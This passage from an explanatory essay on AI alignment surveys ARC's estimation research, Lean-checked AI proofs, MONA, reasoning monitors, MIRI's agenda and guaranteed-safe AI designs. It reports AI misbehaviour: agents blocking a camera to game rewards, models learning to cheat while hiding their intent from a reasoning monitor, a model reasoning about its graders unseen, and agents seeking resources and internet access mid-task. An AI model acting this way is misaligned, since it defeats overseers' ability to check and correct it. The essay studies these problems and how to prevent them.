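These results are impressive, but they are for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and so can't have any inaccessible knowledge. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another one, and this worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only to random networks, and a network stops being random as soon as training begins. ARC has also made progress on networks with a single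 hidden layer in which training sets only the final weights, but by the end of 2025 it had not fully solved even this case.

### A contest that sampling did well in

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on these methods. Contestants write a program that estimates a random network's average outputs from its weights, within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible method to avoid sampling entirely.

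According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first full round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of these entries, which runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The improvement comes from a clever choice of inputs and faster arithmetic, and the method requires no understanding of the particular network.

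Published entries may not be typical of the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, almost none of which had a public description.

For the second round, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio was 1/8 in the first round. In the second it was 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had already done well. At least one entrant used ARC's method as a starting point.

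The first round of the contest shows that ARC hasn't solved even the random case, which it regards as the easy part of the problem. The result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is about the best possible method, not the best one so far. ARC also knew beforehand that its methods broke down in deep networks.

### The plan for trained networks

The researcher Michael Winer described the whole plan for the Alignment Research Center in June 2026. Developers would watch a powerful AI during training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and turn the record into advice for estimating how often the AI would cause a catastrophe. They would then train the AI until the estimate was low enough, without having to wait for it to misbehave.

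Explaining a network may require watching its training. If someone scrambled a network as thoroughly as cryptographers think possible, studying the final weights alone would not reveal how it worked, though someone who had watched every step of training might still know.

This could also help with knowledge that people don't have. Winer's rough idea is that whenever the AI learns a fact, the same fact goes into the advice. If the AI plans to use a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and only the AI knows about the damage, the estimate should still reflect the damage. The same would apply to the transistor trick that Christiano and colleagues imagined, because the overseer would get the fact directly from training without waiting for science to discover it.

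Nobody yet knows how to write such advice. Winer's best guess is that it will resemble a compressed description of the network. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random starting point are in principle a full description of AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. That description is short but takes a very long time to run, so the advice might consist of a series of longer programs that each run faster. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example, and writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

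Real data pose another difficulty. Developers can't work out from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help, so they have to count. Winer thinks this is acceptable because training has shaped the AI to look good to people, possibly by fooling them, while nothing has shaped the world's homework questions in that way. Developers could learn about the inputs from samples and reserve the stricter reasoning for the AI. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

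### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, he wrote that the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. In essentially every case, people have eventually explained surprising behaviour such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, or a search program succeeding 99% of the time when a researcher expected 1%. Nobody can yet explain a large language model's behaviour in this way. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't predict the figure from how the model works. Christiano thinks such models differ from billiard balls only in being far more complicated, and he considers this bet very likely to be correct.

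Christiano's other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians working by hand have discovered thousands of surprising facts and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and he hopes it could find the explanations too if someone set up the search properly, though he gives this less than even odds.

The history of mathematics is some evidence for his view, but perhaps not much, because people choose which problems to work on and remember the ones they solved. They have also sometimes needed centuries to explain a pattern they noticed quickly, and ARC's plan requires an explanation by the time training ends.

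His estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals is lower because those goals require more than either bet and ARC has to reach them before broadly superhuman AI arrives. It would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to networks trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling can't answer. Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure and for smaller benefits along the way, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional benefit from the work of a small organisation, and he sees the programme as a backup in case existing methods fail.

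### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of the programme. He wrote three posts about its obstacles, and Hilton (2025) recommended them on ARC's website in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the words often appear together in its training data, and the full reason involves American political history. ARC has to accept facts like this without explaining them. But if it also accepted "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a fact about the data, the explanation would be worthless, because the nice behavior could be deceptive. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the facts ARC can accept from those it must explain.

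He also worried about wasted effort. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A program that gets credit for deeper explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that plans to deceive people. ARC would somehow have to direct the program to what the network itself has learned.

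A third problem is that some behavior may be hard to explain briefly without referring to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to keep the shelves full, and there may be no other short explanation for why the food is there. But "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is good at its job" explains an accurate picture and a faked one equally well.

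Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had clearer answers than when Matolcsi left. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about the outside data, preferably simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple enough to store in a tiny part of the network. But "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would treat it as a basic fact about the world.

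He answered the concern about wasted effort by saying that ARC no longer chooses an explanation to suit a particular question. It wants one explanation, roughly the same size as the network, which the program learns during training and which should help with typical questions of all kinds. The explanation can leave out unimportant details because the estimator can work them out by running longer. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and its answer is to learn whatever it needs to predict the network's performance.

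He said less about goals. He agreed that if an AI builds another AI, nobody may know whether the new one is safe, and said that ARC's plan isn't guaranteed to solve this. But Matolcsi's example also applies to a single AI guarding a vault, where ARC would still need an explanation that shows how the AI achieves its goal and not just that it will.

Christiano acknowledges that the new answers are clearer partly because they are more ambitious. If ARC has to explain everything inside a network, it can't excuse a failure by calling some behaviour a fact about the data. That makes the programme easier to test but no more likely to succeed. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to comment in detail.

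Another critic compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs, because both build a grand plan on one kind of explanation before showing that it suits the subject. An ARC researcher called the comparison unfortunate but understandable, and was fully comfortable defending only the broad aim of a mathematical approach. Matolcsi himself thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful technique even if the full plan failed.

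### Safe without an answer

Even if ARC succeeded, it wouldn't necessarily have a machine that answers questions honestly. Its most advanced work estimates how often an event will happen, and someone has to define the event precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Suppose the SmartVault's owners define a catastrophe as the camera showing an empty pedestal. ARC's methods might then give an estimate of once in a billion days. But if the AI replaces the diamond with a fake, the camera will never show an empty pedestal, so the estimate will be correct but useless for judging whether the diamond is safe.

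Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that an AI smarter than the system watching for catastrophes could find ways to fool it, and they rely on mechanistic anomaly detection to prevent this. But that is one of the least developed parts of the programme. Winer reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't begin to describe how it would work, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while studying why networks perform well at all. ARC's best results so far therefore concern rare failures that a program would detect if they occurred, rather than the failures that nothing detects, where inaccessible knowledge matters most.

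The two problems overlap. Christiano hopes a good explanation would show, for example, whether an AI tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers could then predict when it would stop being honest, even on questions they can't check.

Anomaly detection could also make a human simulator less dangerous, provided developers apply it to the predictor as well as the simulator. When someone has tampered with the camera, the simulator still bases its report that the diamond is safe on the video looking normal, so a detector that examined only the simulator would find nothing unusual. By examining the predictor too, the detector could find that the video will look normal for a new reason.

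The owners would then know not to trust the simulator's answer, but they still wouldn't know where the diamond was. That may be enough for safety, since they can turn down any plan that sets off the detector. But many of the best plans from a very capable AI will also work for reasons that never came up in training, and the owners would lose those plans too.

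## Using powerful AI only for work that people can check

The SmartVault's owners could also stop trying to find out what their AI knows and accept only work that they can check. The AI could still use its knowledge of transistors to produce that work, but it would not need to report that knowledge, because nobody would act on its claims. How safe and useful this would be depends on what people can check without trusting the AI.

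### Proofs too long to read

Mathematics is the best case for the proposal. In 2026, AIs wrote proofs that nobody could realistically read in full, but mathematicians could still rely on them because a computer had checked every step. The AIs wrote them in Lean, a programming language for writing precise definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms.

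Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. A reviewer had found a gap in an earlier version, and repairing it took about a year. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof for Lean in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The Lean version has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

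The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed AI agents that translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, in 24 days, using 43.1 million lines. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, including errors that experts had missed for decades. One problem was in an argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, avoids that problem by using a different argument.

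AIs have also used Lean to prove things that nobody knew before. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a less important factor,

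2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>.

The exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model discovered this refutation, which also has a Lean proof. The website that hosts the paper lists human understanding of the text as "some parts".

An AI may choose the steps of a proof using an intuition for algebra that no mathematician shares. If the proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is still true, even if the AI can't explain how it found the proof or would lie about it.

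### What the checker leaves to people

This guarantee depends on how reliable the checking is. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead, which may call for extra precautions. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why those precautions may be needed. Lean's logical definition of an operation on text gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed a tick beside it.

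The false proof depended on an extra axiom that compiled code can be trusted, not on a fault in the kernel. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic also ran it through a second, independent kernel. A deceptive AI might well look for bugs like this (Trail of Bits found this one while using GPT-5.6). But people can fix a bug and run the check again, which is much better than having to decide whether the AI is honest.

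It is harder to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this the real issue, rather than bugs in Lean. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there is no largest prime number, and an AI offers one of these statements about the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- For every number *n*, there is a prime larger than *n*.
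- There is a prime that is larger than every number *n*.
- For every number *n* smaller than 0, there is a prime larger than *n*.

All three are well-formed statements in Lean, but only the first is what the mathematician wanted. The second, that some prime is larger than every number, is false, so the kernel would never accept a proof of it. The third is true only because no natural number is smaller than 0. An AI could prove it in a line or two and the kernel would accept the proof, but the mathematician would learn nothing about primes.

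Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, tested ways of catching such errors on 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the errors, and an AI judge caught 63.3%. Their own method looks at what the formal statement implies and what implies it, and compares both with what one would expect from the original wording. It caught 89.6%.

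In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AIs translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, but only 57.7% were both accepted by Lean and judged correct in meaning by two AI judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Feedback from Lean greatly increased the share of translations it accepted, but nearly half of that increase came from translations that the judges rejected. When the agent revised a statement to satisfy Lean's checker, it sometimes changed the theorem.

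Newer models do much better. Among 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that Lean accepted but the judging rejected, a review found only four real errors. However, AIs did that review, including Claude Opus 5.5. If people let AIs check the meaning as well as write the proof, they are again trusting AIs for the one thing the kernel can't check.

The amount people have to read varies a lot. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a program confirmed that Claude's version matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. A statement of the classification has to define 16 infinite families of groups of one type and 26 exceptional groups, among other things. A mistake in one definition could lead to a valid proof that the wrong list is complete.

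Even a correct statement may mean less in practice than it seems to. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean theorem correctly states the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The hypothesis is false, but the algorithm doesn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster.

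People may also wrongly assume that a valid Lean proof confirms the written explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. The Lean code verified the theorem but not the argument it was supposed to translate.

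Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the theorem either way. But a reader who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas is relying on something Lean's kernel may not have checked.

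Engineers can use the same method on software, for example to prove that a program never lets one user read another's files. The method is harder to apply to the SmartVault, because proving that the diamond will stay in the room requires a mathematical description of the room, the camera and the possible thieves, and the kernel can't check whether that description matches the real building. If the AI knows a fact about transistors that the description leaves out, it could give a valid proof and still tamper with the camera.

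### Approving steps instead of results

Most useful work has no formal proof, so supporters of checking have looked for weaker checks. In process-based supervision, developers reward an AI for each step based on whether people think the step is sensible, rather than on its results. A related idea, myopic training, optimises each action without credit for what happens later, so the AI gets no reward for setting up a trick that succeeds ten steps later.

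Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined the two in *MONA* (2025). An overseer approves or disapproves of each action based on its likely consequences, but training never reinforces an action based on its actual later consequences. In one test, an agent on a small grid earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to move only one box, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others.

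*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives the published cheating rates as 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA. In another of the 2025 experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while the programs got worse. Rewarding the model for tests that were approved, without credit for passing them later, avoided this.

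The SmartVault's owners would want this result, because an AI could learn to block a camera in the same way. But the approvals in the grid test came from a program that already knew the intended plan. The 2026 study also tested an overseer that had to learn what to approve. In its best small-scale run, that overseer's caution prevented any cheating, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the overseer that already knew the plan.

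Tuning can reduce this loss, but some of it comes with the method. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. A trainer who rewarded only moves experts approved of would have discouraged it. An AI trained this way can still be better than its overseers at thinking of good steps, as long as they can recognise those steps as good.

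Approval also does not prevent a trick that fits into a single step. If an AI proposes a fake diamond that looks perfect, the overseer will approve it, and training will reinforce whatever produced it. Short-term training also does not guarantee short-term goals, as Christiano warned in 2020.

### Reading the reasoning

Developers could also require an AI to reason in ordinary language, and they could reject any answer whose reasoning they can't follow. This looks feasible because current models write out a long chain of thought before they answer hard questions.

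Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only its actions. But when the researchers also penalised the stronger model for reasoning that revealed its cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

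Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got less encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a planted clue to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to use the clue more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

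These findings are compatible. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to reason in writing to work out a complicated way of cheating. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025 and found that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. So readable reasoning is most informative about long, deliberate plans, which are also the most worrying.

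Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can't count on models to keep writing out their reasoning. During training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about its graders without writing about them. Models may also need to write less as they learn to do more work internally.

Even completely faithful reasoning would leave some knowledge inaccessible. A model might write "this design feels fragile" because it cannot describe more precisely a pattern it has learned from millions of designs. A reader can understand the sentence and believe that it reflects the model's reasoning, but cannot check whether the design is fragile. Developers can either reject the remark and lose the benefit of what the model has learned, or accept it without verification.

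### Can a checkable output change the situation?

Yudkowsky argues that safety requires a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the chips used to train AI. He claims that if an AI's output is powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act, people can't check it first and then use it safely.

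His reason is that such a plan would have to rely on things the AI has worked out and people haven't, since otherwise people could have thought of it themselves. People therefore couldn't predict all of the plan's effects. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct diagram of an air conditioner but wouldn't know why cold air comes out, because they don't know the physics it uses.

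The proofs of 2026 show that people can sometimes check what they could not have produced, without following every step. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about effects in the physical world. A practical method for 3-SAT would be a better test, because it could break many codes and anyone could verify its solutions. OpenAI's algorithm is far from practical. Even if it were practical, the kernel would confirm only that the method works, and nobody could prove what would happen once a government started using it.

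I think Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for a single drastic act, although people might be able to check that a plan is safe enough without predicting all its effects. The claim matters less if people don't need such an act. For example, software with a proof that intruders can't take control of it might help labs protect their models from theft. Yudkowsky would reply that this won't stop another developer from building a dangerous AI a few months later. Whether that is true depends on whether governments can restrain developers.

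Accepting only work that people can check also doesn't control what an AI does while producing that work. The OpenAI agents that looked for resources and internet access in 2026 did so in the middle of their work. Even an AI that writes perfect proofs would still need to run on secure computers.

### A proof, a drug and an economic plan

To rely on a machine-checked proof from an AI, people need to trust the proof checker's kernel, the axioms and their own reading of the theorem. The AI's intentions hardly matter, and checking the proof takes little effort compared with producing it. But the check doesn't guarantee that people will reach correct conclusions when they apply the theorem to the world.

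Suppose an AI proposes a drug for heart failure and can't explain why it would work. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding them, and they can test this one in a randomised trial. They give the drug to patients chosen at random, and people who have nothing to do with the AI record what happens. If those patients live longer than the others, this is good evidence that the drug works, regardless of how the AI came up with it.

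But a trial can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. If 3,000 people take the drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. A three-year trial can't reveal that the drug causes dementia after ten years. Chemists often run this risk with drugs they design themselves, but they have no reason to choose a molecule because its harms appear late. An AI with bad aims might choose one for that reason. If it had predicted the dementia, the doctors would need it to tell them so honestly, because the trial wouldn't reveal the danger.

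A national economic plan is much harder to check. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI for a ten-year plan to raise living standards. Officials can check the arithmetic and the sources, and the AI could even prove in Lean that the plan produces the most growth in a given economic model. But the economy may not behave like the model. The ministry also can't compare the results with what would have happened without the plan, because it can't run the same country both ways. Regional pilots would help, but some effects, such as changes in the exchange rate, appear only when the whole country adopts a policy.

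The ministry would also have to choose what to measure. A plan could raise recorded incomes for ten years while making the government dependent on the AI's advice, and each policy in it might look reasonable to the officials who approved it. The officials could insist on small, reversible steps that they understand. The AI would still be a very good adviser, but they would have to reject any plan that relied on its unexplained judgement, and those plans might work best.

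People gain more by skipping checks when an AI's work is harder to check, so the pressure to drop this restriction becomes serious. Checking is quick in mathematics, takes years in medicine and may be impossible for a national plan. Christiano and colleagues gave this pressure as their reason for not relying on people to avoid AIs that choose plans for their predicted results, even when people can't understand the plans.

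People sometimes keep requiring checks despite the pressure to drop them. Many countries have required drug trials for decades, although companies could make money sooner without them. But a regulator can keep an untested drug off the market, and no country falls far behind its rivals by waiting for trial results. A government that refused economic or military plans it couldn't check would have no regulator to stop its rivals from accepting such plans, and it could fall far behind.

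## Building powerful AI by a different design

A government under pressure to accept plans it can't check would have a better option if someone could build an equally capable AI with a different design. Developers today train an opaque network by judging its results, then have to find a way to extract what it has learned. Some researchers want a design whose knowledge people can read, and others want one that is safe even if its knowledge can't be read. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants an AI with no motive to hide what it knows.

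### What MIRI was looking for

MIRI says it was the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out its first research agenda in 2014, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know what reliable reasoning would look like in principle, for example how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself, and how it could trust a successor much smarter than it is.

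MIRI's researchers also studied uncertainty about mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, a statement of arithmetic has a probability of 0 or 1, because it is either true or false. But someone who has not calculated the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π would sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. In 2016, they found an algorithm, called logical induction, that assigns probabilities like this. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

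*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the goal of such work as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI didn't expect the results to serve as instructions for building an AI. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, but later mathematicians found better concepts that let students today understand it. Soares thought people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a task. He worried that they could build one anyway, just as evolution produced human brains without any model of the process.

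In the same update, MIRI said it was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start, which is closer to a different way of building AI. Developers would presumably know where beliefs were stored in such a system, as they don't with a trained network. MIRI said it was not trying to match machine learning's efficiency and did not expect its algorithms to classify cat pictures any time soon. It kept the technical details secret, so outsiders can't judge how promising the work was.

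Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because they thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before powerful AI arrived. Soares was not sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

In June 2020, about six months before this announcement, Christiano wrote his phrase about "despair" and the hope of finding some other way. The phrase was unfair as a description of MIRI's mood in 2018, when Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. It also left out deconfusion, which was supposed to help whoever built powerful AI. But Christiano was right that MIRI was not trying to get honest answers out of trained networks. MIRI expected any AI built on principles like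 those of existing systems to be too opaque to align. By the end of 2020, the phrase was if anything too optimistic, because MIRI had lost most of its hope in its own alternative as well.

MIRI, which Christiano associated with finding another way to build powerful AI, is now mostly trying to prevent anyone from building it. It wants companies to stop developing AI until someone solves alignment. MIRI (2025) says that its main work is now communications and governance, though it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it has since roughly tripled its reserves.

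### Designing a system instead of searching for one

The researcher Alex Flint thought Christiano had been too quick to dismiss other ways of building AI. His *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Researchers there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network that predicts them accurately. They also want to know why the planets move this way, but they can't find the law of gravity in the network's millions of weights. They could train the network to explain itself, but because they have no correct explanation to compare its answers with, they can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible.

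Flint blames the way developers build these systems. They define a large set of possible programs, set up a test, and search for a program that scores well. Engineers design chopsticks and microwave ovens from parts they understand rather than by search, so Flint finds it strange to talk as if search were the only known way to make something sophisticated.

The planets also show what a designed system could offer. A program based on Newton's laws contains the mass of the Sun, *M*, as an explicit number. Anyone can calculate it from the radius *r* and period *T* of a planet's orbit (treated as a circle) and the gravitational constant *G*:

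*M* = 4π²*r*³ ÷ (*GT*²).

For the Earth, *r* is about 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres and *T* is one year, so *M* is about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms. People can look this number up in the program without relying on it to report the number truthfully.

Flint assumed that the network had in some sense discovered Newton's laws. A commenter doubted this because ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky well without those laws. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested something very similar in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits accurately, then trained it further to report the forces on the planets. The law implied by its answers looked nothing like Newton's and varied with the solar systems they used. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits. In a case like this, the network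 contains no law of gravity to extract, so people have to find one themselves.

Christiano replied to Flint that design's success in other fields was a reason for hope, but that search was far outperforming it in AI. Nobody had a record of competitive designs to build on, so he thought "design" was close to just meaning finding some way to do it. He was more optimistic about the future, because AIs might become the designers. Until then, he preferred to prepare for developers to keep using search, and said he would fall back on design if that approach began to look hopeless.

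Some systems combine design with training. AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in and looks ahead with a method that people wrote, while its successor MuZero has to learn the effects of the rules. A commenter pointed out that MuZero was only somewhat better, so building in the rules sacrificed little performance. But both programs judge positions with a trained network, and the designed part doesn't help explain those judgements.

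A more serious difficulty with design is that even if engineers understand every line of a learning program they write, what the program later learns from reading a book is not in that code. Someone working on an architecture of this kind commented that all the problems of alignment remained really hard, including inaccessible information. Flint agreed that a designed AI would probably still search for explanations and plans once it was running. His proposal would give people a better idea of where to look for the AI's knowledge, but they might not understand what they found there.

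Understanding AI well enough to design it could also be dangerous. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that humanity's prospects are poor without a science of artificial minds, but that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment.

### Reading a network that never acts

Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, uses a trained network as a source of knowledge that people then act on themselves. As *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes it, developers train a model only to predict some data, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't pursuing goals of its own. They then use the same tools to find out what it has learned. For example, a hospital might train a model to predict which patients will develop a disease, discover that the model relies on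 a certain protein, and have its own scientists investigate the protein.

Interpreting the predictor's network is a direct attempt to make inaccessible knowledge readable. It also avoids the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, because nobody trains the predictor to answer questions. But that choice returns if people can't interpret the network by hand and instead train a second model to describe it in words, as with the activation oracles of 2025.

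Lisa Schut and colleagues tried something like this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that influenced its moves, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. All four did better the second time. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, so nobody had to put them into words.

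This is encouraging because it shows that experts can learn from a network something that no person taught it. But the study was small, and the researchers scored the puzzles by whether the players chose AlphaZero's moves. This works in chess because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games. If the question were whether someone had tampered with the SmartVault, a network's skill at predicting video wouldn't show that people had correctly interpreted its concept of tampering.

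The study also illustrates that people can learn from an AI and still be less capable than it is. The grandmasters learned a few concepts, but AlphaZero could still beat any of them. An AI that runs a factory or defends a computer network uses thousands of such concepts at once and makes many decisions a second. People who had to learn the concepts and make the decisions themselves would be much slower, and some of the knowledge would probably be too complicated for them to use. Microscope AI looks best suited to science, where a single discovery can be valuable and there is time to test it.

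### Proving that an action is safe

Other designs try to keep people safe without extracting what the AI knows. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues propose a system with three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple has led a programme on this approach at ARIA, a British government research agency, with applications such as balancing an electricity grid.

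Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts. According to the world model, customers will draw between 60 and 80 megawatts through it, and the AI's controls can add at most 15. The line will then never carry more than 95 megawatts, whatever the AI does. The AI may use knowledge of the weather or people's habits that no engineer has, but people can rely on this limit without learning what the AI knows or wants.

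As with a proof about the SmartVault, the limit holds only if the model is right. Let ε be the highest chance of a disaster that the proof allows, and δ the chance that the world model leaves out something important. Then

Pr(disaster) ≤ ε + δ.

If the proof gives a risk of one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly incomplete, people can only be sure that the risk is below about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change this. The model might leave out a faulty meter, for example, or a message that would persuade an operator to raise the limit.

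Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring the proof to hold for many different models at once. They can also compare the model's predictions with the sensor readings and hand control to a simple backup system as soon as the two disagree. A third option is to use theories of how to reason when none of the models is exactly right, such as infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel developed. These measures should help with honest mistakes and surprises, but they help less against an AI that knows something neither the sensors nor the models capture.

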